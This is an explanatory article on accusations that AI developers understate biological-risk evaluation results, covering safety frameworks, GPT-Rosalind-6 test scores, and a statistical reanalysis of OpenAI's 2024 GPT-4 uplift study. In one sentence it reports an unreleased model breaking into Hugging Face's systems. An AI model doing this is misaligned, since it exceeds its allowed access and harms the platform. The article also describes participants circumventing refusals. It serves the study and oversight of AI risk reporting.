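# Accusations that AI developers understate biological risk findings

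## What developers report about biological risk, and what understating it would mean

Companies that build large AI models test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the main developers discussed here, usually publish the results when they release a major model, along with a judgment of how serious they are. Since early 2024, a small group of outside researchers, a former OpenAI employee and a watchdog organisation have accused the companies of making the results look more reassuring than they are. Some accusations concern a single sentence in a summary and others concern whole policies, and some are easier to prove than others.

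The tests are meant to measure biological uplift, which is how much better a person does at a biological weapons task with a model than with existing resources such as the internet. Most developers' rules depend on novice uplift, the help a model gives to people with little or no biology training, because it could make attacks more frequent. Very few people could make such a weapon unaided, and OpenAI says it worries that a model able to help beginners with known threats would make attacks by non-state groups more likely and more common.

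### From a test to a published rating

A developer first runs the model through a set of tests. Staff then compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Each company sets its own thresholds in this policy, called a safety framework. If the model has reached the threshold, the safeguards must be in place before release; otherwise it can be released without them. The developer then describes the tests and its conclusion in a system card, which some companies call a model card or model report.

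OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process in the most detail. Every model it covers goes through automated tests, and each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may be dangerous enough to matter. Staff compile the scores for an internal committee. When a score passes the indicative threshold, the committee can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for slower and more expensive research. OpenAI calls the finding a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Most of the disputes are about this judgment, because it lets a company publish both high scores and a low rating without breaking its own rules.

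On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its main model, GPT-6 Astra, for biology and drug research that is set to refuse fewer sensitive questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), an Argentine press account of the system card, reports the results of a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. The model scored 78.3% when OpenAI took its most common answer over 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusals. OpenAI also computed a second score that treats every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training may hide. That score was 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80%.

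The same model can score above or below the line on the same test, depending on how refusals are counted. OpenAI used the higher figure, found the model over the line on three of four tests, and kept it at High, the framework's biological threshold for meaningful help to novices. GPT-6 Astra has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) as GPT-Rosalind-6, but it scored only 63.3% with no credit for refusals. It refused 29.2% of the questions, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. A reader who saw only the 63.3% would think the model was less capable than it is.

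Developers draw on several kinds of evidence besides question sets like this one. Multiple-choice and short-answer tests can show that a model has specialist knowledge, though a correct answer is weak evidence that a beginner could use it. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model at length and try to get dangerous help from it, which can show how good they judge its advice to be. A randomized uplift trial assigns people at random to work with or without the model and can show whether the model itself changes what they achieve. A wet-lab trial has participants carry out harmless procedures and can show whether the advice still helps in hands-on laboratory work.

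The evidence that bears most directly on novices also tends to cost the most, so it appears least often in system cards. OpenAI runs its automated tests on every model its framework covers, but reserves red-teaming, wet-lab studies and outside assessments for "deep dives" when its committee wants more evidence. The range of tests keeps growing. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, identifies three exploratory tests he had not seen before: predicting whether unpublished experiments would support a hypothesis, inventing new computational methods, and measuring how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. These seem more relevant to what a model could do for an expert, or by itself, than to what it could do for a beginner.

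### The three safety frameworks in late 2026

OpenAI's framework has two biological levels. A model is High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to halt development of a Critical one until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, makes recommendations that OpenAI's top leadership approves or rejects, and a board committee has oversight. The text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026,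 when it published a separate document on its legal duties. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the framework. No replacement appears among the items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

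The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use non-novel weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and to reach it a model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain ASL-3, the stronger safeguards it introduced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, which include automated filters on dangerous requests and tighter security. For CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. Its stricter recommendations are for the whole industry, and it says that it cannot commit to following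 them alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The decision needs the approval of the board and the trust only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk rivals already create.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of April 2026, covers Google DeepMind's models. A model reaches its "Critical Capability Level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. This version also introduced a lower "tracked" level for significant but not severe harm. Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level. When a model reaches that threshold, Google assesses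 how close the model is to the critical level, and may respond with safeguards or, if it judges the critical level still distant, by moving the threshold. A release needs the approval of "the appropriate governance function", which Google does not identify. The newsletter Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall but called its governance section thin, and criticized the system for still relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that no model had reached the critical level, and that Google would not launch such a model without appropriate mitigations.

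The companies also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world that has no generative AI, and Anthropic, for its novel-weapons level, gives as an example a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because if it moved up every year, it would include the previous generation of models, and a company could truthfully report almost no uplift from a very dangerous system. Google can still consider rival models later, when it judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It can then count in the release's favour that someone else already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards.

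All three leave the verdict to people inside the company that wants to sell the model, which is where the critics' suspicion starts.

### What crossing a threshold costs

A developer that finds its model over a threshold faces added expense and delay. The best-documented example comes from cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then made new monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost, compulsory in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most capable models. It also paused some of that training for about two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the rating and the need for stronger safeguards during development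 and before release. The rating wasn't the only cause of these measures. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that incident would have cost money whatever the rating.

Refusals are a particular problem in biology because much of what a vaccine researcher asks resembles what an attacker might ask. A model that refuses nearly three in ten questions on a biological-risk test will also refuse some paying scientists. OpenAI responded by building a separate product line, Rosalind, for organisations it vets, including Amgen and Moderna. Besides vetting, this requires contracts and access controls, and it leaves a smaller market.

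The companies acknowledge the tension. Anthropic writes that its safety goals can run "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and Google speaks of "balancing safety with innovation". A finding of high risk could once, in principle, have had far greater consequences for Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite loosened that commitment.

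Two things weaken the motive to understate risk. First, OpenAI notes that it can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so protecting a second High model takes less work than protecting the first. The motive should therefore be strongest when a company's models first reach a risk level, and weak afterwards until they approach the next one. Second, companies want to advertise what their models can do. On the day OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High, it also advertised the model's gains in biology, including a rise from 28.9% to 49.6% on a medicinal chemistry test. A company that wants drug firms as customers has no interest in looking bad at biology. A motive is a reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

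### What counts as understatement

From here on, "understatement" means a published claim that makes a risk look smaller than the developer's own evidence supports, whether or not anyone intended it. A company that faithfully summarizes poor tests can still leave the public badly misinformed, but that is a failure of measurement. It becomes understatement if the company knew the tests were poor and left that out. Anthropic (2026) still has an admission from October 2024 on its policy page that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability, for instance by letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt. An internal report had recorded the gap, and Anthropic thought there was little risk that its measurements were seriously low. Disclosing the gap gave outsiders the chance to disagree.

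Honest uncertainty can also look like understatement from outside. OpenAI says in its framework that it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A company that states this kind of doubt in its conclusions is not understating its findings. If it responds to the doubt with a precautionary classification, treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold without claiming proof, it is if anything overstating the risk. Mentioning the doubt deep in a report but leaving it out of the summary is a problem.

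A misstated result can also be a plain error. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected Astra's score on a SecureBio biology test in the Astra system card from 61.6% to 59.2%. Astra had been run with web search on, while the comparison models had not. The mistake made Astra look slightly more capable than its rivals, so it overstated the risk. Such errors are unsurprising, since in-house teams and outside evaluators often work under intense time pressure, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. But honest mistakes should sometimes overstate risk and sometimes understate it, so a long run that all understated it would start to need another explanation.

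Redaction is harder to judge. It becomes understatement when the remaining text suggests a milder conclusion than the full document would, but some details of a biological test could help an attacker and should not be published. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarize its results. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports alongside its system cards, and in these it commits to disclosing the existence of each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Anthropic commits to an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report also covers a model that has crossed its separate threshold for automating AI research. Otherwise, heavy redaction of the biology sections would not require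 a review unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for one.

A low risk rating can also be correct but badly argued. AI Lab Watch's blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that Google DeepMind declared Gemini 2.5 Pro free of dangerous weapons-related abilities based on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison and no explanation of what result would have changed its conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the report, but it doesn't show whether the rating was right.

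A critic who alleges understatement has to show what the developer knew, what it published, and that the published account was more reassuring. What the developer knew is hard to prove because most of the evidence is in internal documents. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from other industries in which such evidence came out. Merck obscured worrying data on its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and asbestos companies promoted their products as benign while their own research contradicted them. No internal documents have to leak if a system card reports strong scores in one place and a mild conclusion in another, because the developer plainly knew its own scores. Many of the accusations against AI companies are of this kind.

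A company can also understate risk by not distinguishing marginal risk, the danger its own model adds, from absolute risk, the total danger. It may believe that its model adds little because rivals already offer as much, and then write only that the risk is low. Readers can't tell which kind of risk the company means unless it specifies. Anthropic has promised to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small.

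Suppose a developer runs an uplift trial with 60 novices, having decided beforehand that a gain of 25 percentage points would be cause for concern. Of the 30 who have only the internet, 6 complete the task, compared with 11 of the 30 who also have the model. The difference is 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about minus 6 to plus 39. The developer could write, "The model gave no significant advantage." It could also write, "More people succeeded with the model, and the trial was too small to tell whether this was chance or a gain well above our level of concern."

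Both sentences are true of the same data, if "significant" in the first means statistically significant. The first still understates the finding, because most readers will take it to mean that the model doesn't help, and the developer knew from the interval that the result couldn't exclude a very large effect. The writer may have meant no harm and just followed the habits of academic abstracts. The charge of understatement would be weak if the interval appeared right beside the sentence. A third summary, "the model nearly doubles the success rate", would overstate the evidence, so it fails the last part of the test.

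In the second case, a developer tests a small model on four-option questions. The model scores 24%, about the same as guessing, while specialists score 70%. In the system card, the developer reports only that the model does not reach the threshold. That rating is correct and fully supported by the evidence, so the developer has not understated its findings. But an outsider can't know this, because the developer could have written the same line about a model that scored 75%. A low rating alone gives readers almost no information, and those who distrust the company have no reason to change their minds. This is why McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out. The developer reported too little, but a critic who called this concealment would be overclaiming.

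### The charges and the people who make them

Critics make four main accusations. The first is that developers describe results more mildly than the data warrant. The second is that developers set or interpret thresholds so that strong results do not trigger safeguards. A common dispute here concerns rule-out tests, which are easier than the real task. Failing one shows that a model lacks the dangerous ability, but passing one is much weaker evidence that the model has it. The third accusation is that safety reports come late, contain too little information or never appear, and the fourth is that companies change their criteria between releases. Only the first directly accuses developers of understatement, while the others describe conditions that would make understatement easier to commit and harder to catch.

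Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, made the best-known early version of the first charge, against OpenAI's early 2024 study of whether GPT-4 helps people create biological threats. He has long been sceptical of what large language models can do, so he was an unusual person to argue that a company had understated a model's abilities.

Luca Righetti, who works on AI and biological risk at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, was the corresponding author of the 2025 STREAM standard. He argues that published reports don't give enough detail, particularly on how human specialists do on the same tests, for anyone to check the companies' conclusions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, an independent website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, goes further. He thinks the companies mostly fail to explain why strong-looking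 results indicate safety at all, and that they measure less capability than their models have.

Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024 and has written independently since. He argues that companies should test the most dangerous version of a model that a determined misuser could produce, and that they often don't. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, is less concerned with the science and compares companies' published safety commitments with what they then did.

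These critics are not fully independent of one another. Stein-Perlman's post thanks Adler for suggestions, and the STREAM paper cites both Adler and Righetti's own earlier work on the failings of model reports. When several of them make the same point about the same system card, their agreement may count for less than that of several independent readers.

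## Wording milder than the data in OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

The oldest of these disputes began on 31 January 2024, when OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find the information they would need to make a biological weapon. The standard GPT-4 in the trial was a version from June 2023, far weaker than OpenAI's main models today, so neither side's interpretation of the results applies to current systems. The case matters because OpenAI published the design, scores and raw data, so outsiders can compare what the company wrote with what it found. This is rarely possible with later models.

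### What the participants did

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to work with the internet alone and half to work with the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25. Everyone attempted five written research tasks, one for each stage the study identifies in making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks. Each concerned a different process and agent, so that nobody would learn a complete recipe. Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The median time was a little over three hours, and only two people ran out of time.

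An outside virologist scored each answer from 1 to 10 without knowing whether its writer had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader also checked them. The accuracy score measured whether the answer contained the key steps, with 10 meaning the task was completed successfully. The completeness score measured whether it contained the practical details needed to carry out those steps. OpenAI also recorded how inventive the answers were, how long they took and how hard people found the tasks, and saw no clear effect of GPT-4 on any of these.

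Experts used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions directly, while students used the standard version, which sometimes refuses. OpenAI noticed that students spent a good deal of time trying to get around the refusals. The students' small gain therefore reflects GPT-4 with its safety training, and probably understates how much the underlying model could have helped them.

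| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only / internet and GPT-4 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 |
| Version of GPT-4 | Research-only | Standard |
| Conversations with a refusal | 3 (about 1%) | 30 (about 10%) |
| Average gain in accuracy, out of 10 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Average gain in completeness, out of 10 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

Accuracy rose on almost every task in both cohorts. On magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts without it. OpenAI was more doubtful about completeness, because language models write long answers and people searching the web don't write down every detail they find.

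OpenAI wrote in its summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". It then said that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive, and a few paragraphs later that the effects were not statistically significant. Footnote C qualifies that last statement.

### The Bonferroni correction and footnote C

Two groups of 25 people will rarely get exactly the same average score, even if they work under identical conditions. If the GPT-4 group happens to include more people who know the subject, it can score higher even if GPT-4 is useless. Statisticians therefore calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if GPT-4 had no effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

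This convention allows a false alarm in one of every 20 tests of a useless treatment, which becomes a problem when a study runs many tests. *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications*, a short statistical guide, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in *c* tests as 1 − (1 − 0.05)^*c*. For ten tests the chance is 40%, assuming the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest remedy. It divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.01. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole study at 5% or less. But real effects also have to meet the stricter threshold, and *Etymologia* (2015), a note on the history of the term, records the common criticism that the method is too conservative when there are many tests.

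OpenAI says in an appendix that it compared the groups on every metric for each task and cohort. It used one-sided t-tests, which weigh the difference between two averages against the spread of individual scores and look only for an improvement. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, 50 independent tests would have a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing 0.05 by 50 gives a corrected threshold of 0.001, though the appendix doesn't say what number OpenAI divided by. None of the differences passed OpenAI's corrected threshold.

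In footnote C, OpenAI concedes that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". Total accuracy means a participant's accuracy over all five tasks together. OpenAI gives no p-value, doesn't say the same of completeness or any single task, and doesn't specify which participants' difference it means. The footnote follows a statement that "these differences" were not significant, where "these differences" are the gains of both cohorts. According to a press report quoted in the blog post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, the difference in the footnote covers all participants.

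With 25 people on each side, a gain passes the uncorrected test if it is larger than about 0.47 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average). The students gained 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, which would pass only if their total scores had a standard deviation of about half a point or less, and that is implausibly small. The experts gained 0.88 points, which would pass with a standard deviation of up to about 1.9 points. If OpenAI pooled all 100 people, the average gain would be 0.57 points and the limit about 1.7 points. The footnote therefore almost certainly concerns either the experts or everybody together.

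### Marcus's argument

Marcus responded in his newsletter soon after the study appeared. He thought that OpenAI had analysed its data in a way that underreported the risk, though he guessed that it had done so by accident. His argument has four premises:

1. The study asked one question that was obvious in advance, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and one question needs no correction for multiple tests.
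2. Groups of 25 are too small for a missing significance result to mean much.
3. A non-significant result can't show that there is no effect.
4. Experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which is unlikely to be luck.

He concluded that OpenAI should have treated the gain in accuracy as significant, and that the study should leave readers more worried than comforted.

Marcus's argument depends mostly on the claim about a single question, which standard advice partly supports. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, written for a medical journal, recommends that a trial name one primary outcome in its protocol and say there how it will adjust for any others. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its primary outcome beforehand, it could have tested that outcome at the 0.05 level, and Marcus would be right.

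The study doesn't show that OpenAI chose accuracy as its main outcome in advance. OpenAI lists accuracy alongside four other metrics and mentions no preregistration, meaning an analysis plan filed before the data come in. Calling a hypothesis obvious once the results are known is a much weaker justification, because someone who had seen a large gain in completeness could have said the same about completeness. Marcus seems to accept some of this, since he asks for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test. Even if accuracy were the only outcome, OpenAI would still be testing two cohorts, which would lower the significance threshold to 0.025.

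OpenAI's position is also awkward. Its one-sentence summary of the study focused on accuracy, and it is hard to justify headlining one outcome while applying a statistical penalty for testing 50. The penalty was also harsher than it needed to be. The graders scored accuracy and completeness from the same written answers, so the tests overlap heavily and don't offer 50 separate chances of a false alarm.

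Developers could resolve this disagreement fairly easily by publishing both the raw and the corrected p-values, with effect sizes and confidence intervals. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by MIT researchers on how to run uplift trials, recommends this because a strict correction can hide a real risk. OpenAI published effect sizes and raw data, but mentioned the uncorrected result for its headline measure only in a footnote, without a number.

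OpenAI agrees with Marcus on sample size, writing that 100 participants allowed it to detect only very large effects. It kept the number down partly because of cost and partly because each participant learns something about biological threats. With 25 people on each side, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain was at least about 0.7 standard deviations at the ordinary significance threshold of 0.05, or about 1.2 at a threshold of 0.001. Behavioural scientists usually call 0.8 a large effect, so with the full correction the study would probably have missed even a large one.

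Marcus goes further and doubts that statistical significance would be in question with more participants. This assumes the gain is real. A larger sample would make the estimate of that gain more precise, but the estimate could also shrink.

He is also right that a non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent, but OpenAI never claimed that it did. In the study's discussion section, the company interpreted its results to mean that the research-only GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". It also warned against relying on significance alone. The usual methods are designed to avoid false positives, but a false negative may do far more harm when the question is whether a model is dangerous.

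### What "at most" would need

The main problem with OpenAI's summary is the phrase "at most." The average gain of 0.88 points is an estimate that one can reasonably call mild. But "at most" is a claim about how large the true gain could be, and neither an average nor a failed significance test sets an upper limit.

If the experts' total scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the data would be compatible with a true gain of up to about 1.7 points, nearly double the published average. That standard deviation is near the largest at which their gain would pass the uncorrected significance test, and a smaller one would lower the limit. OpenAI could have calculated the limit from its own scores and printed it beside the sentence.

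Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for this purpose. A researcher first sets the largest effect that would still count as harmless, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. OpenAI said that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, so it could not set that limit. Without one, it is also difficult to say that the uplift was mild in any sense that matters for safety.

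The summary slightly understates the finding by the definition used here. OpenAI knew how uncertain its estimate was, and the summary's opening phrase left out the upper end of that uncertainty. But OpenAI calls the result inconclusive in the next sentence, and the same page includes the limits of the sample, the argument against significance testing and the footnote. OpenAI also posted the data, which a company trying to hide the result would not have done.

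### Five coins, and four experts against one

Marcus also makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the correction. He compared how many experts in each group scored at least 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had picked as a cause for concern, and found that the GPT-4 group was ahead on all five tasks. If GPT-4 made no difference, he reasoned, each task would be like a coin toss, and the chance of the GPT-4 group leading on all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3%.

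The calculation is correct for five separate coins, but the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain more careful researchers, they would tend to do better on every task, so a single chance difference between the groups could produce all five leads. If people's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.5, for example, and GPT-4 had no real effect, the GPT-4 group would still have a 1 in 6 chance of a higher average score on all five tasks. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 1 in 2.

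OpenAI used a different process and agent for each task, which would have weakened the correlation between results, since knowing one topic well doesn't help much with another. General skill at searching the literature would have preserved some of the correlation. The true probability that GPT-4 users would do better on all five tasks by chance is therefore above 3%, by an amount that depends on correlations anyone could calculate from the raw data. Marcus also chose the experts after seeing that the students' results were less striking. With two cohorts, the chance that GPT-4 users do better on all five tasks in at least one of them is about 6%, even if each result is an independent coin flip, so his calculation has the problem that the Bonferroni correction is meant to solve.

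In the formulation task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored 8 or more, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus wrote that one could read this as experts being four times more likely to succeed. "Succeed" is too strong, since OpenAI treats only a full 10 as successful completion. The bigger problem is that the comparison rests on the five people who scored 8 or more.

Fisher's exact test shows how little five people can prove. Assume that GPT-4 made no difference. Then the same five experts would have reached 8 in any case, and the random assignment only decided which group they landed in. There are 2,118,760 ways to pick five people out of 50. In 316,250 of them, four come from the GPT-4 group and one from the other (12,650 ways to choose the four, times 25 ways to choose the one). In another 53,130, all five come from the GPT-4 group. Adding these gives 369,380, so

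p = 369,380 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.17.

Chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in six. OpenAI used a related method, Barnard's exact test, which is often a little less strict and gives a p-value of about 0.12 here. Neither figure is close to 0.05, so the result would not be significant even without the Bonferroni correction. The ratio is also very fragile. If one of the four had been in the internet-only group, the split would have been three to two, with a p-value of 0.5.

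The high scores are still some evidence. OpenAI reports in an appendix that GPT-4 increased the total number of tasks on which experts reached 7 or 8, and that the effect was "moderately large" though not significant. Together with the gain in average accuracy and the footnote, this makes it more likely than not that the research-only GPT-4 gave the experts some help. The study can't show how much, and there is very little support for the claim that it made them four times as likely to do anything.

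### What the study could not test

In a March article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) thought that OpenAI's conclusion might be overstated for a different reason. The participants looked up information and wrote it down but never tried to make anything, so the experiment could show how well people found information but nothing about "threat creation". He made the same criticism of a January RAND Corporation study, in which 15 teams drafted plans with or without a chatbot and the researchers found no significant difference.

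This objection is sound. GPT-4 might have been less useful than the scores imply, because someone with a good written answer can still fail at the bench. It might also have been more useful, because a person in a laboratory can ask it for help when something goes wrong, and a written exercise gives little chance of that. OpenAI itself said that information alone is not enough to create a threat. Later studies, including the small pilot *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), have put participants in real laboratories.

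Walsh also points to the scoring. An answer that missed an early step got no credit for the later steps that depended on it, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who got everything wrong. This method is defensible if the aim is to measure whether a plan would work, but it doesn't capture partial help, which is the kind a mid-2023 model was most likely to give.

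Some of the criticism was inaccurate. Walsh writes that the results would have been significant without the correction, but OpenAI conceded this only for total accuracy. He also says that the experiment used a single threat scenario, although each task concerned a different agent. Marcus complained that OpenAI had not reported its statistical test or p-values. The appendix names the tests and gives p-values for the analysis of high scores.

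OpenAI appears never to have replied to Marcus in public. It did run another trial with Gryphon Scientific, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Experts and novices worked with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a research-only version of GPT-4o that doesn't refuse requests. The design fixed one weakness of the earlier study, since novices could now get the research-only version. OpenAI reported this trial in much less detail, showing pass rates in a chart without giving the number of participants or any statistical test in the text. It rated GPT-4o's biological risk as low.

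### How the summary travelled

Most people learned of the study through its summary. The day after publication, Anders (2024), in the Semafor news digest *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, repeated "at most" and quoted Gizmodo's suspicion that OpenAI, under pressure from policymakers, wanted to ease the public's concerns. The newsletter item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* went well past anything the company had written by calling GPT-4 "no more risky than online search". OpenAI isn't responsible for every careless headline, but this one would have been harder to write if the summary had opened with the experts' 0.88 and the words "too small a study to tell".

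Later research papers also use the short version of OpenAI's finding. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists it in a table of earlier trials as at most mild uplift, not significant after correction. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting raw p-values beside corrected ones, but their own table in the same paper lists the study as a ratio of 1.15 between people with GPT-4 and people without it, "not significant".

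## Strong test scores read as proof of low risk

The gains in the GPT-4 study were modest, and the argument was about their size. By September 2024 OpenAI had a model with much higher scores, o1-preview, which was its first model trained to reason at length before answering. In its system card, OpenAI (2024) rated the model's biological risk Medium, on a scale that was then Low, Medium, High and Critical. Medium meant that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. High, then as now, concerned help to novices.

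Under the policy of the time, too, OpenAI could not have released a model rated High until safeguards had reduced the risk, whereas a Medium rating required no special measures.

OpenAI justified stopping at Medium by writing that making a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It had not yet tested this in a laboratory, but was developing such tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the meantime, it used written tests of laboratory knowledge as an early indicator. Righetti reviewed three of those written tests that autumn and found that o1-preview had done well on two.

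### When a failed test is reassuring

Written tests can support a low rating through what evaluators call a rule-out argument:

1. The test is clearly easier than helping a novice, so any model that could help a novice would pass it.
2. The model clearly fails the test.
3. Therefore the model can't meaningfully help a novice.

A test can show that a model is unable to help a novice only if the model fails it and any model able to help would pass. Passing doesn't show whether the model can help, because many models might pass an easy test and still be useless to a novice. Failing doesn't show it either if the test is harder than helping a novice or has little to do with it, just as someone who can't win a rally might still be able to drive a lorry across a city.

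Some invented numbers show how much each premise matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model can help novices, and that 98% of models with that ability would pass an easy test, as would 60% of models without it. If the new model fails, the chance that it can help novices drops to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises to 41%. Now suppose the test is so hard that half of the dangerous models fail it, along with 90% of the harmless ones. A failure then lowers the chance only to 19%, which is a weak reason to release a model without safeguards.

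A pass is still some evidence of danger. Five passes on easy tests of this kind would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to 83% if the tests were independent. They aren't, since a model that knows a lot of biology will tend to pass them all, so the true figure would be lower. But a company can't treat a string of strong scores as neutral.

Righetti asked whether the published tests could support OpenAI's conclusion if they were read this way. OpenAI never set out its reasoning in this form.

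### Three tests for o1-preview

| | ProtocolQA | Tacit-knowledge test | Cloning Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| o1-preview before safety training | 74.5% | 69.1% | 39.4% |
| o1-preview, near-final version | 73.1% | 66.7% | 36.4% |
| o1-preview, final version | 81% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Human experts | About 79%, with Google | Not reported | About 60%, with specialist software |

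ProtocolQA comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology. Each of its 108 multiple-choice questions introduces a mistake into a published laboratory procedure and asks how to fix it. Righetti thought this was on the easier end of real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence that the model couldn't help a novice. But the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, about the same as experts who had Google. OpenAI reported the model's score without the experts' score, which FutureHouse had already published.

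With 108 questions, chance could move a score of 81% by about seven points either way, so the model's score was statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The 74.5% in OpenAI's chart is not a clear failure either, because its margin of error extends past 79%. The second premise therefore fails here whichever version of the model one uses.

Gryphon Scientific wrote the tacit-knowledge test with OpenAI. Its questions cover details that people usually learn from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. Neither organisation published sample questions, so outsiders can't judge how difficult it is, though Righetti thought a clear failure could be decent evidence. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, scoring 69.1% against 66.7%. A month earlier, the *GPT-4o System Card* had reported 69% for GPT-4o under slightly different scoring. The claimed improvement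 was about as large as the difference between GPT-4o's scores under the two methods.

The larger gap was the missing expert score, without which nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had passed or failed. Even specialists disagree about the right answers to difficult multiple-choice questions, and Righetti noted that reviewers had found only 43% of the virology questions in one popular benchmark free of errors. If the Gryphon test had similar problems, the model's 69% might already have matched an expert's score.

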